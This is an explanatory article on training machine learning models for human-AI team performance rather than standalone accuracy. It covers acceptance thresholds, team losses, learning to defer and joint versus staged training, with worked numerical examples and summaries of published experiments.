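# Training AI models for human-AI team performance instead of standalone accuracy

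## What does it mean to train a model for the team?

Training for team performance covers machine learning methods that score a model during training by the result it reaches together with a person. Ordinary training scores only the model's own answers. The difference matters because people use many models to inform their own decisions. For example, a hospital may use a model to predict whether a patient will return soon after discharge, and a doctor reads the prediction before deciding whether to enrol the patient in a costly follow-up programme. Banks use similar models to assess borrowers, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In each case, a person can accept, override or ignore the model's prediction.

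*Standalone accuracy* is how often a model is right when it decides without a person. *Team accuracy* is how often the final decision is right when a person and a model decide together. Developers usually maximise standalone accuracy and expect team accuracy to improve as a result. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, using the analogy that the best-ranked tennis player does not necessarily make the best doubles partner.

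### Ordinary training

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". For each case, it gives every category a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers collect cases with known answers and change the parameters in many small steps to lower a penalty called the loss.

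The standard penalty is *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct answer costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. A confident mistake therefore costs far more than a hesitant one. Training minimises the average over all the cases:

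standard loss = average of ℓ( m(x), y )

Here x is the information about a case, m(x) is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty. As Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) point out in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, this average gives every case the same weight. The penalty on each case depends only on the correct answer and the probability the model gave it. The formula doesn't account for whether a person will read the answer, or whether that person would have been right without it.

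### Confidence, calibration and capacity

A model's *confidence* in a case is the highest probability it assigns to any answer. *Calibration* means that this confidence matches how often the model is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is important for teams because people often use a model's confidence to decide whether to follow it.

Calibration is weaker than it sounds, however. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the stated probability must equal the actual average. If 30% of all defendants reoffend, a program that outputs 30% for every defendant is perfectly calibrated for the single group "everyone", but it does not distinguish between defendants. At the other extreme, every distinct case forms its own group, and calibration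 requires the true probability for each one. Machine-learning practice usually falls between these extremes, grouping cases by the program's stated confidence.

*Model capacity* is how complex a pattern a model can represent. Bansal and colleagues' 2020 experiments include Moons, a textbook problem in which two kinds of points form interlocking crescents. A linear model, which can only separate them with a straight line, reached 88.5% accuracy, while a small neural network, which can separate them with a curve, reached 100%. The linear model has to misclassify some points, and the choice of loss determines which ones.

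Extra capacity does not always help, because a more flexible boundary cannot make up for information missing from the records. On the four real datasets in the same experiments, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the network and the linear model performed within about half a percentage point of each other.

### Three ways to share the work

In the *advice* arrangement, the model advises and the person makes every final decision, as when a radiologist consults an image-reading program before writing a report. The arrangement is the same if the system shows its material only some of the time. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that chooses when to reveal supporting information, and the person still decides each case.

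Under *deferral*, the system decides whether a human or a model handles each case. Online platforms often moderate content this way. A model removes posts that plainly break the rules, and ambiguous posts go to a human moderator. When a model gives advice instead, the person decides whether to set it aside, based on experience of when it fails. Training losses for deferral must score the assignment of cases as well as the answers.

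In *joint action* the person and the model both act, over many steps, towards one goal. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze in which a language model and a person each control a figure, and the team wins when either figure reaches the target. Only one figure moves per turn. The language model can move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or leave the move entirely to the person. The best division of work depends on where the figures stand, so it can change from turn to turn. Three of the four language models tested involved the person in roughly 80% of opening moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. The four human players all co-wrote the paper, so the study is weak evidence of how people in general would respond to such a partner.

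Nalisnick and colleagues divide the field differently, into assistance, delegation and *combination*, in which a formula merges the person's prediction with the model's. For example, astronomers have identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's.

### The team loss

All these arrangements allow the same change to the training objective. Developers keep the usual penalty but apply it to the final decision instead of to the model's answer:

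team loss = average of ℓ( f(x, m(x), h(x)), y )

The new symbols are h(x), the judgement the person would reach alone, and f, the rule that turns the case, the model's answer and the person's answer into a final decision. When the model gives advice, f describes what the person does after seeing it. Under deferral, f returns either the model's answer or the person's, depending on which of them the system sent the case to. In joint action, the outcome of a sequence of moves takes the place of the final decision, and training scores that outcome.

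If the person accepts every recommendation, f always equals m(x) and the team loss equals the standard loss, so ordinary training is the correct method. If the person ignores every recommendation, f always equals h(x), and changing the model cannot affect the team loss. Training for the team differs from ordinary training only when *reliance* (how often, and on which cases, a person follows the model) falls between these extremes.

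The price of the team loss is that developers need facts which ordinary training does not require.

- The person's skill. Developers need to know how often the person is right alone, and on which kinds of case. This information costs money: before training their model, Mahmood and colleagues paid 206 people to label images without help, to find out which images people found hard.
- The person's acceptance behaviour. An *acceptance model* is a formula or a trained predictor of when a person will follow a recommendation. A simple one supposes that people take advice whenever their confidence in their own judgement falls below some threshold.
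- The costs. A missed diagnosis may matter more than an unnecessary test, and a doctor's time has a price. *Team utility* is the value of the final decision minus the cost of mistakes and of human effort. Bansal and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, award one point for a correct decision and subtract set amounts for a mistake and for the work of solving a case without the model.

If every mistake costs the same and effort is free, maximising team utility amounts to maximising team accuracy.

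### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. The person is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones without help, and takes advice only on the hard ones. A developer can supply model A, which is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, or model B, which is right on 60% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones.

| | Easy cases right (of 50) | Hard cases right (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
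|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Model A alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Model B alone | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Person with model A | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Person with model B | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Model A has the higher standalone accuracy, so a developer who judges the models by that measure will choose it. But the team does no better with A than A would do alone. Model B is less accurate alone, but with it the team reaches 85. This is *complementarity*, which means the team does better than either the person or the model alone. B's mistakes on easy cases don't hurt the team because the person never takes its advice on them. The team would still reach 85 if B were wrong on every easy case, as long as its answers on the hard cases stayed the same.

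There is reason to doubt that last result, because it assumes that the person's behaviour is fixed. Suppose the person sometimes follows advice on easy cases too. Following A on these cases doesn't change accuracy, since A and the person are both right 90% of the time. But each time the person follows B on an easy case, the chance of a correct decision falls from 90% to 60%. B's ten-point lead disappears if the person follows it on two-thirds of the easy cases.

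The person might also start to ignore B. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people lose trust in a model that contradicts them where they feel sure of themselves. In their formula, the chance that a person follows advice on uncertain cases equals the share of confident cases on which the model and the person agree. Suppose the person is confident on the easy cases in the example, each of those cases has two possible answers, and the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. A then agrees with the person on 82% of the easy cases and B on only 58%. The team would score about 74 with A and about 79 with B, so B's lead would shrink to less than five points. The formula is a guess with some support from earlier studies of trust, and real people could react more sharply or hardly at all.

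People also learn where a model goes wrong, and what they learn affects the team's performance even when the model's accuracy does not change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line with recommendations from an AI named Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which neither earned nor lost money. The workers could not learn the inspection task itself, so they could earn money only by working out when Marvin failed.

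Workers earned more when a single description, such as "red and square", covered the system's mistakes than when they had to learn two. When mistakes could also occur outside the pattern, the share of workers making the better choice stayed close to half throughout. The researchers concluded that equally accurate systems can produce different team results. The study had 25 workers in each condition. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to guard against careless play, which probably also removed some people who tried and failed to learn the pattern.

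In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same game and replaced Marvin halfway through with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. When the new version made new kinds of mistakes, teams scored lower than teams that had kept the old one, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it.

People who understand a model's faults can avoid triggering them, as well as choose better between accepting and overriding its answers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which the AI stopped attacking in certain situations. Players who understood the fault moved their own units to prevent those situations. A fixed rule f that only picks between two answers leaves out this kind of adaptation.

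The example also assumes that no available model combines A's record on easy cases with B's record on hard ones. Such a model would get 85 cases right alone, and the team using it would also get 85 right, so a developer could choose the best model by standalone accuracy, without any team loss. The two measures conflict only when improving accuracy on hard cases lowers accuracy on easy ones, for example because the model has too little capacity.

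Mahmood and colleagues produced a conflict of this kind with photographs of easily recognised objects and of dog breeds that people confuse. An ordinary model was right on 86% of the objects and 61% of the dogs. A model whose training gave more weight to the images people found hard was right on 63% of the objects and 71% of the dogs. The conflict arose partly because the researchers stopped training both models early, at a target accuracy of 65%. They did this because full training made the models so accurate that a person had little to add. In further simulations with other target accuracies, the model trained for the team kept its advantage, though the size of that advantage varied.

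## Why can a less accurate model be the better teammate?

The 100-case example assumed that the person follows advice on hard cases and ignores it on easy ones. In their 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues instead worked out when a sensible person would follow advice, based on what the person stands to gain or lose. Solving a case takes effort, so the person accepts the model's answer when it is reliable enough to justify saving that effort, and otherwise ignores it. As with model B, mistakes in the ignored answers don't hurt the team. If giving up accuracy there produces more answers that the person can rely on, the team does better with the less accurate model.

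Bansal and colleagues answered the question in their paper's title with "No" in one version of the abstract. In the version AAAI published in 2021, they wrote "not necessarily", which fits their results better.

### Payoffs and the acceptance threshold

The model shows the person one recommended answer and its confidence in that answer. The person can *accept*, which makes the recommendation the final decision, or *solve*, which means ignoring the recommendation and working out the case alone. The team then earns:

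| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β is the penalty for a wrong decision, which is at least as large as the reward for a right one, and λ is the penalty for the person's effort. Bansal and colleagues assumed the person is right with the same probability, a, on every case they solve. They also assumed the person treats the model's confidence as the true chance that its recommendation is right, and picks whichever option has the higher expected utility.

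Let p be the model's confidence. Accepting earns 1 with probability p and loses β otherwise, so on average it pays

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

Solving pays on average

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The person accepts when accepting pays at least as much as solving. The −β on both sides cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

accept when p ≥ c, where c = a − λ/(1 + β)

The threshold c is the person's own accuracy minus a discount for the effort saved. If effort carries no penalty, the person accepts the model's answer only when the model is at least as likely to be right as they are. The discount shrinks as the penalty for mistakes grows. For someone who is right 90% of the time and has an effort penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 65% when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and about 82% when it is 5.

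### An example with two calibrated models

Suppose β is 1, λ is 0.5 and a is 1. The person is always right when they solve a case, but the effort uses up half of the reward, so solving always earns 0.5. The threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The task is to tell which of two equally common illnesses a patient has. Each patient's record contains a blood test and a scan. The blood test points to the right illness in 74% of patients. The scan is clear for half of the patients and points to the right illness in 80% of those, but for the other half it is no better than a coin toss. The developer's model is so simple that it can use only one of the two. A calibrated model that uses the blood test has a confidence of 0.74 for every patient. A calibrated model that uses the scan has a confidence of 0.8 for half of the patients and 0.5 for the rest.

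| | Accuracy | Log-loss | What the person does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-test model | 74% | 0.573 | Solves every case | 0.50 |
| Scan model | 65% | 0.597 | Accepts half, solves half | 0.55 |
| Model using both | 77% | 0.498 | Accepts 32%, solves 68% | 0.61 |

The blood-test model beats the scan model on accuracy and log-loss, so ordinary training would select it. But its confidence never reaches 0.75, so the person solves every case and the team earns 0.5 per case, the same as the person would earn without a model. With the scan model, the person accepts the advice wherever the scan is clear and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on each of those cases. They solve the rest for 0.5 each, so the team averages 0.55.

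Calibration doesn't distinguish the two models, because it depends on how finely a model groups the cases, as Nalisnick and colleagues stress. The blood-test model puts all patients in one group and is calibrated over that group. The scan model splits them into two groups, and its advice for one of them is reliable enough for the person to accept.

The scan model's advantage also depends on the penalty for the effort of solving a case. If the penalty is below 0.4, the person solves every case themselves whichever model they have, so the two teams tie. Between 0.4 and 0.64, the scan model is better. Above 0.64, the blood-test model is better, because the person accepts the model's answer on every case, so overall accuracy matters more than having a group of very reliable answers.

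The last row of the table shows a model with enough capacity to use both results. If the blood test and the scan make their mistakes independently, its confidence is 92% when a clear scan agrees with the blood test, 58% when a clear scan disagrees, and 74% when the scan is unclear. It has the highest accuracy, the lowest log-loss and the highest payoff. Accuracy and payoff conflicted only because of the restriction to one test.

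Bansal and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with clusters of coloured points and a model that can only separate the colours with a straight line. The most accurate line puts one cluster on the correct side but passes so close to it that the model has low confidence there, so the person has to check those points. Tilting the line gives the model high confidence on that cluster but puts another cluster on the wrong side. The tilted line is less accurate, but the person can rely on it for more correct answers.

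### When accuracy and team utility agree

Suppose a model gives the true probability of each answer on every case, given the information in the record. No other model that reads the same record can have a lower average log-loss, and choosing the more likely answer each time gives the highest possible accuracy. The same model is also the best advisor, because the person can only accept its answer or solve the case themselves, and the true probability is all they need to pick the better option. A developer who could produce this model would not need a team loss.

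To produce it, the developer needs a type of model that can represent the true probabilities and enough data to find them. The person then has to read the probabilities rationally and know nothing important that the record leaves out. Researchers have studied what happens when each of these conditions fails.

**Limited capacity.** *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a classifier's limited capacity can reduce the team's performance when a rule called the *rejector* assigns each case to either the classifier or a human expert. In staged training, developers make the classifier as accurate as possible and then fit the rejector to it. In joint training, they choose both at once, so the classifier can specialise in cases the expert gets wrong.

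They measure capacity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a type of model can sort into two categories in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat page, it is three. They proved that for any type of classifier with VC dimension d, some task and some expert exist for which joint training lowers the team's error rate by at least 1/(d + 1), even with unlimited data. For straight lines, that is 25 percentage points. They also proved that, with well-chosen types of model, the reduction is never larger than the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's.

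Both limits shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible. A linear model with 714 inputs, as in the hospital data that Bansal and colleagues used, has a VC dimension of 715, and the lower limit falls to about 0.14 percentage points. These limits describe the worst possible task, so they don't predict the gap on a typical one. Charusaie and colleagues checked the trend on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was always right on five classes and guessed on the rest. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier. They point out that a large classifier may still need the expert's help to reach the lowest error, though its developers may not need to know about the expert while they train it.

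Joint training needs the expert's answer on every training case, and experts are expensive. Staged training needs those answers only for the rejector and can train the classifier on every case with a known outcome. Charusaie and colleagues proved that staged training has the better error guarantee when expert answers are scarce and the model can represent the best possible classifier. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, staged training did better when the expert had labelled only a small share of the photographs. Joint training improved when the classifier first learned from the remaining photographs, but it still did worse than staged training when expert answers were few.

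They also proposed a way to ask the expert fewer questions. The method keeps every description of the expert's mistakes that fits the answers so far, and asks only about cases on which those descriptions disagree. In theory, the number of answers needed then grows with the logarithm of the required precision, while with random questioning it grows roughly with the square of the precision. The proof assumes that one of the descriptions is exactly right and that some classifier and rejector together make no mistakes. They tested the method only on an artificial task with a single input.

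Research on business decisions suggests that ordinary training can even lead to better final decisions. A shop deciding how much stock to order can fit a probability distribution to past demand and then order the best quantity for that distribution, which resembles ordinary training. Or it can choose the distribution whose resulting orders would have cost the least, which resembles training on a team loss. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that fitting first leads to better decisions when the family of distributions includes the true one and data are plentiful.

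*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) extended this to model families that only come close to the truth. Fitting first then makes very bad decisions rarer, while tuning for cost does better when the family is far enough off. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), an exactly right family is "rarely seen in reality", and the advantage of tuning for cost depends on the family's error being large compared with the noise in the data. The comparison with human teams is loose, since these proofs concern decisions that can vary by small amounts, such as order quantities, while a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem themselves. But it suggests that a developer with a nearly adequate model could do worse by switching to a team loss.

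**Information that only the person has.** More model capacity can't make up for information that only the person can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) studies software agents to which a person hands a task without reviewing the result. For instance, a shopping agent knows the market trends, and the customer knows their own needs. In one worked example, the correct action is a number, such as the highest price worth paying. The customer sees which of four situations applies, the agent sees one of four market signals, and every combination is equally likely.

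| Situation | Correct number for signals 1, 2, 3, 4 | Customer's error | Ordinary agent's error | Team agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| 4 | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

Errors are average squared distances from the correct number. The customer always answers with the average for the situation, and the ordinary agent with the average for the signal, the best either can do alone. The customer hands situations 1, 2 and 4 to the agent and keeps situation 3, where the customer is always right. The team's average error is then 54.5.

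The agent will never have to deal with situation 3, so a better design for the team leaves that situation out of the agent's averages. The agent's answers for signals 1, 2 and 4 then fall from 14, 12 and 10 to 5.3, 2.7 and 0, and the team's error drops to 5.3. If the redesigned agent worked alone in all four situations, its average error would be about 268, compared with 202 for the ordinary agent.

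The redesigned agent does better because the handover carries information. If the customer has passed on the task, situation 3 doesn't apply. Capacity doesn't explain the difference, since both agents can give a different number for every signal. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the ordinary agent can be worse for the team by an arbitrarily large margin, and that finding the best design is computationally intractable in general. They do give efficient methods for several common cases. A developer could instead retrain the agent repeatedly on the tasks that people hand over. This often worked well in the paper's simulations, but it can settle on a suboptimal design. The analysis assumes that both customers and the developer know in which situations the agent does better than the customer.

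When a person sees a model's advice before deciding, and the decision depends only on the model's calibrated confidence, a simple threshold is the best rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) considered people who also weigh their own judgement, and assumed that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when the model's confidence or their own goes up. They proved that on some tasks every such person falls short of the best possible decisions, even if the model gives the true probabilities for the record it can see. The person's private information can change how the model's confidence relates to the true probability. For example, among patients about whom a doctor already feels fairly sure, higher confidence from the model might go with a lower chance of illness.

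An experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) gives this some support. In it, 703 people played an online card game with an AI advisor, and they tended to do better when the advisor's confidence was more in line with their own. Amin and colleagues say that the approach of Bansal and colleagues relies on strong assumptions, including that the user is rational.

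### Training on the team's payoff

To train a model for this kind of teamwork, Bansal and colleagues turned the payoffs into a score for each case. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The score is

(1 + β)q − β, if the model's confidence is at least c

(1 + β)a − β − λ, if it is lower

The loss is the negative of this score. With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, the score is 2q − 1 when the person accepts the advice and 0.5 otherwise. In a task with two categories, the score therefore stays at 0.5 while q is between 0.25 and 0.75, then rises linearly to 1 as q increases. When q is below 0.25, the model is confident and wrong, and the person accepts the mistake. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5 as q falls below 0.25, and reaches −1 as q approaches zero.

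The flat stretch makes training difficult. Training adjusts each parameter using the *gradient*, the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the adjustment. A new model with random parameters has low confidence on most cases, so nearly all cases fall on the flat stretch. In the researchers' first attempts, the loss didn't change at all. They got around this by starting from a model already trained to be as accurate as possible. Even then, only cases with confidence above the threshold influence the training.

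They also considered a loss that equals log-loss where the person accepts the model's recommendation and stays constant elsewhere, but it improved results only marginally at best. Another option was to give more weight to the cases that the person will accept. Those weights depend on the model's own confidence, which changes during training, and in early trials the process tended to swing back and forth. Mahmood and colleagues later avoided this problem by basing the weights on the person's confidence, which stays the same while the model trains.

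### What the simulations found

The main experiments used six datasets. Two were artificial, the Moons problem and "Scenario1", which has 10,000 points from a pattern like the one with the tilted line. The other four were real records of German borrowers, American credit applicants (the Fico data), criminal defendants and hospital patients (the MIMIC data). For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear model and a small neural network on log-loss, then retrained them on the team score with β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a = 1. They averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test cases. The experiments used the acceptance rule in place of human participants.

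They measured the results in two ways. *Expected utility* is the average of the score defined above. *Realised payoff*, which they call empirical utility, counts the actual right and wrong decisions and pays each one according to the payoff table. These are the results for the linear models, before and after retraining:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
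| Fico | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| MIMIC | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Recidivism | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Moons | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Scenario1 | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets for the linear models and on five for the neural networks. The trade-off on MIMIC looks worthwhile, since expected utility rose by 0.066 while accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. The retrained models usually behaved as intended, making more high-confidence predictions and losing accuracy on cases that the person would solve anyway.

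However, realised payoff fell on all four real datasets, for both the linear models and the neural networks. The only clear gains, of about 0.06, were on Scenario1, which the researchers had built to contain the conflict.

On Fico and recidivism, retraining raised expected utility, but the retrained models had low confidence in every case and were no more accurate than a coin toss. The person therefore solved every case, and the team earned 0.500, the same as a person working alone. Because expected utility with the accurate models was below 0.5, Bansal and colleagues concluded that those models had made the teams worse than an unaided person, and that such cases raise the question of whether to use a model at all. The realised payoffs don't support this. With the accurate linear models, the teams earned 0.575 on Fico and 0.520 on recidivism, more than the person would have earned alone,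 so retraining replaced helpful models with ones that added nothing.

### Why the two measures disagree

The researchers described the disagreement as an instance of a known machine learning problem, in which a model improves on its training loss but gets worse on the measure people care about. Part of the disagreement arises because their score uses the probability the model gave to the correct answer, while the person's payoff depends only on whether the recommended answer was correct.

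On patients with a clear scan, the scan model has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so the person earns 0.6 on average by accepting its answer. But the score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 when the model is right and 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 when it is wrong, so it averages only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

A model can raise this score without improving any decision. If it gave the same answers with a confidence of 1.0, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but it would be badly overconfident and the person would earn the same as before. The model can also raise the score by lowering its confidence until the person solves the cases, because solving scores 0.5 and calibrated advice at 0.8 scores only 0.36. The person would then lose 0.1 per case. With these payoffs, calibrated advice with a confidence between 0.75 and about 0.85 scores less than solving, even though the person earns more by accepting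 it. This is probably why the Fico and recidivism models stopped giving advice.

The results on Moons fit this explanation. The neural network was right on every case before and after retraining, but its expected utility rose by 0.049 while its realised payoff rose by only 0.006. Bansal and colleagues favoured expected utility partly because they thought it encouraged calibrated confidence, but the arithmetic suggests the opposite.

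The researchers also suspected that training was getting stuck on poor solutions. To test this, they cut each dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively through the possible linear models, a method that cannot get stuck. The models selected for expected utility again had higher expected utility on all six datasets. Their realised payoff still fell on five, by 0.004 to 0.017, so poor optimisation could not be the whole cause.

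A direct search for the models with the best realised payoff found ones that beat the most accurate models on new cases in four of the six datasets. The gains were 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons, but only 0.007 on recidivism and 0.005 on MIMIC. On Fico and German, the chosen models did slightly worse on new cases because they had fitted the training data too closely. The search was small, and its results are averages over five random seeds. They support the claim that a less accurate model can earn the team more, though the gains on real records are tiny. The search is also not a practical training method. Realised payoff changes in jumps as answers flip from wrong to right, so gradient-based training can't use it, and an exhaustive search is infeasible for models with hundreds of features.

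### Human skill and the cost of mistakes

Bansal and colleagues also varied the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes, using linear models and measuring expected utility. When the person was right 80% of the time instead of always, the acceptance threshold fell from 0.75 to 0.55 and the gains from retraining grew. On Fico, the gain was 0.013 with a perfect person, 0.071 at 90% accuracy and 0.133 at 80%. On MIMIC, the corresponding gains were 0.066, 0.111 and 0.127. Their explanation is that a less accurate person accepts advice on more cases, which gives a better advisor more chances to help. With the 80% person, the Fico and recidivism models no longer shifted toward low-confidence predictions.

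The flaw in the score affects these figures too. The accurate Fico model was right on 72.9% of cases, so a person who accepted all of its advice would earn about 0.46 per case. That is more than the 0.39 expected utility of the team with the retrained model. Much of the reported gain could therefore come from higher stated confidence rather than better decisions.

A larger penalty for mistakes had mixed effects on the gains. As β went from 1 to 5, a perfect person's confidence threshold for accepting advice rose from 0.75 to about 0.92, and the person accepted less advice. The gains of 0.066 on MIMIC and 0.102 on Scenario1 disappeared, and the small gain on recidivism almost did. The gains on Fico and Moons grew slightly, and the gain on German credit grew from zero to 0.118. The accurate German model's expected utility had dropped to 0.367, and retraining raised it to 0.485, still below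 the 0.5 the person would get alone. The researchers concluded that a model's recommendation may not always add value for extremely high-stakes decisions.

They named studies with real people as the next step and warned against copying the behaviour assumed in their simulations, where the person accepts every confident recommendation without checking it. If the patients or the working conditions change, a model can be confident and wrong in ways that did not show up in its record, and a person who has stopped checking will not notice.

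## How is a model trained when some cases go to a person?

Developers of a model that advises people have to guess when people will follow its advice. Under deferral, the system decides whether the model or a person answers each case, so developers can train that decision along with the model.

### The system loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach *learning to defer*. Their model either answers a case or passes it to a decision-maker, and the loss depends on whose answer the system used:

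system loss = average of (1 − s) × ℓ( m(x), y ) + s × [ ℓ( h(x), y ) + fee ]

The switch s is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers it to a person. For a kept case, the loss is the usual penalty on the model's answer. For a deferred case, it is the penalty on the person's answer plus a penalty for using the person's time. Training can change which cases the person receives, but not the person's answers.

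Older methods let a model refuse cases when it is unsure. In *rejection learning*, which goes back to work by Chow in the 1950s, every refusal carries the same penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a refusal, the model should refuse whenever its confidence is below 80%. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's penalty is the same on every case, for example because the person is always right.

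They illustrate the difference with skin cancer. A model may be bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a refusal rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients are better off with the model's answer. Suppose 100 patients fall into three groups, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each:

| Group | Patients | Model right | Doctor right |
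|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigmented marks | 40 | 95% | 90% |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 20 | 65% | 55% |
| Conditions the doctor knows well | 40 | 85% | 95% |

Working alone, the model and the doctor would each diagnose 85 patients correctly. If the model refuses every case below 80% confidence, the doctor receives the 20 patients in the middle row and the team gets 83 right, fewer than either would alone. If the model defers wherever the doctor is more accurate, the doctor receives the 40 patients in the last row and the team gets 89 right. Those 40 deferrals add four correct diagnoses, so they are worthwhile only if the fee is below 0.1 per patient.

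Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of health-insurance patients. They had no record of real decisions, so they trained a second classifier to simulate the decision-maker and gave it information that the model lacked. For the defendants, that information was whether the person later reoffended violently, which reveals the correct answer in those cases. In one experiment, they made the decision-maker less accurate than the model by reversing its answers 30% of the time for defendants below the average age. The deferring model learned to send the decision-maker fewer of these younger defendants and more older ones. The deferring model was more accurate than rejection learning at every deferral rate, and the best deferring models beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

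This shows that training with this loss can reveal a person's weak spot when it matches a recorded attribute. But the researchers created this weak spot themselves, and a real judge's lapses may not match any recorded attribute.

### Joint training and model capacity

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compares joint training with staged training, in which developers train the model and the deferral rule one after the other. The paper's system can consult a person on a case for a fee. It could then weigh the person's answer against the model's, but it did better when it just adopted the person's.

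For joint training, they blended the two answers instead of choosing one. If q is the system's inclination to consult, from 0 to 1, the loss on each case is

ℓ( q × h(x) + (1 − q) × m(x), y ) + fee × q

Suppose the person would get a case right, and q is the probability that the case goes to them. If q is 0.9, raising the model's probability for the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the log-loss by only 0.06. If q is 0.1, the same improvement lowers it by 1.07. Training therefore concentrates the model's capacity on the cases it is likely to handle itself.

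One version of the system learns q directly. Another, called *value of information*, estimates the correct answer given the record, the answer the person would probably give, and the correct answer once the person's answer is known. It consults the person when the expected improvement is worth more than the fee.

The researchers used two tasks with recorded human answers. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The human answer was one volunteer's label, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The human answers came from a panel working under realistic time pressure, and the correct answers came from an expert with unlimited time. Only 127 of these images had panel answers.

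The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (mistakes plus fees) of the value-of-information system, compared with training in sequence. The averages and ranges cover fees from 0 to 0.2.

| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | – | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
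| CAMELYON16 | 1 | – | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.03% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

The benefit of joint training shrinks as the network grows, and on CAMELYON16 it nearly disappears with 50 hidden units. This agrees with the theory of limited model classes that Charusaie and colleagues later developed. The one exception is on Galaxy Zoo, where joint training of the systems that learn q directly cut the loss by 10–15% with one layer but by 29% with two. The differences on Galaxy Zoo were statistically significant, but several on CAMELYON16 were not, because the dataset is so small.

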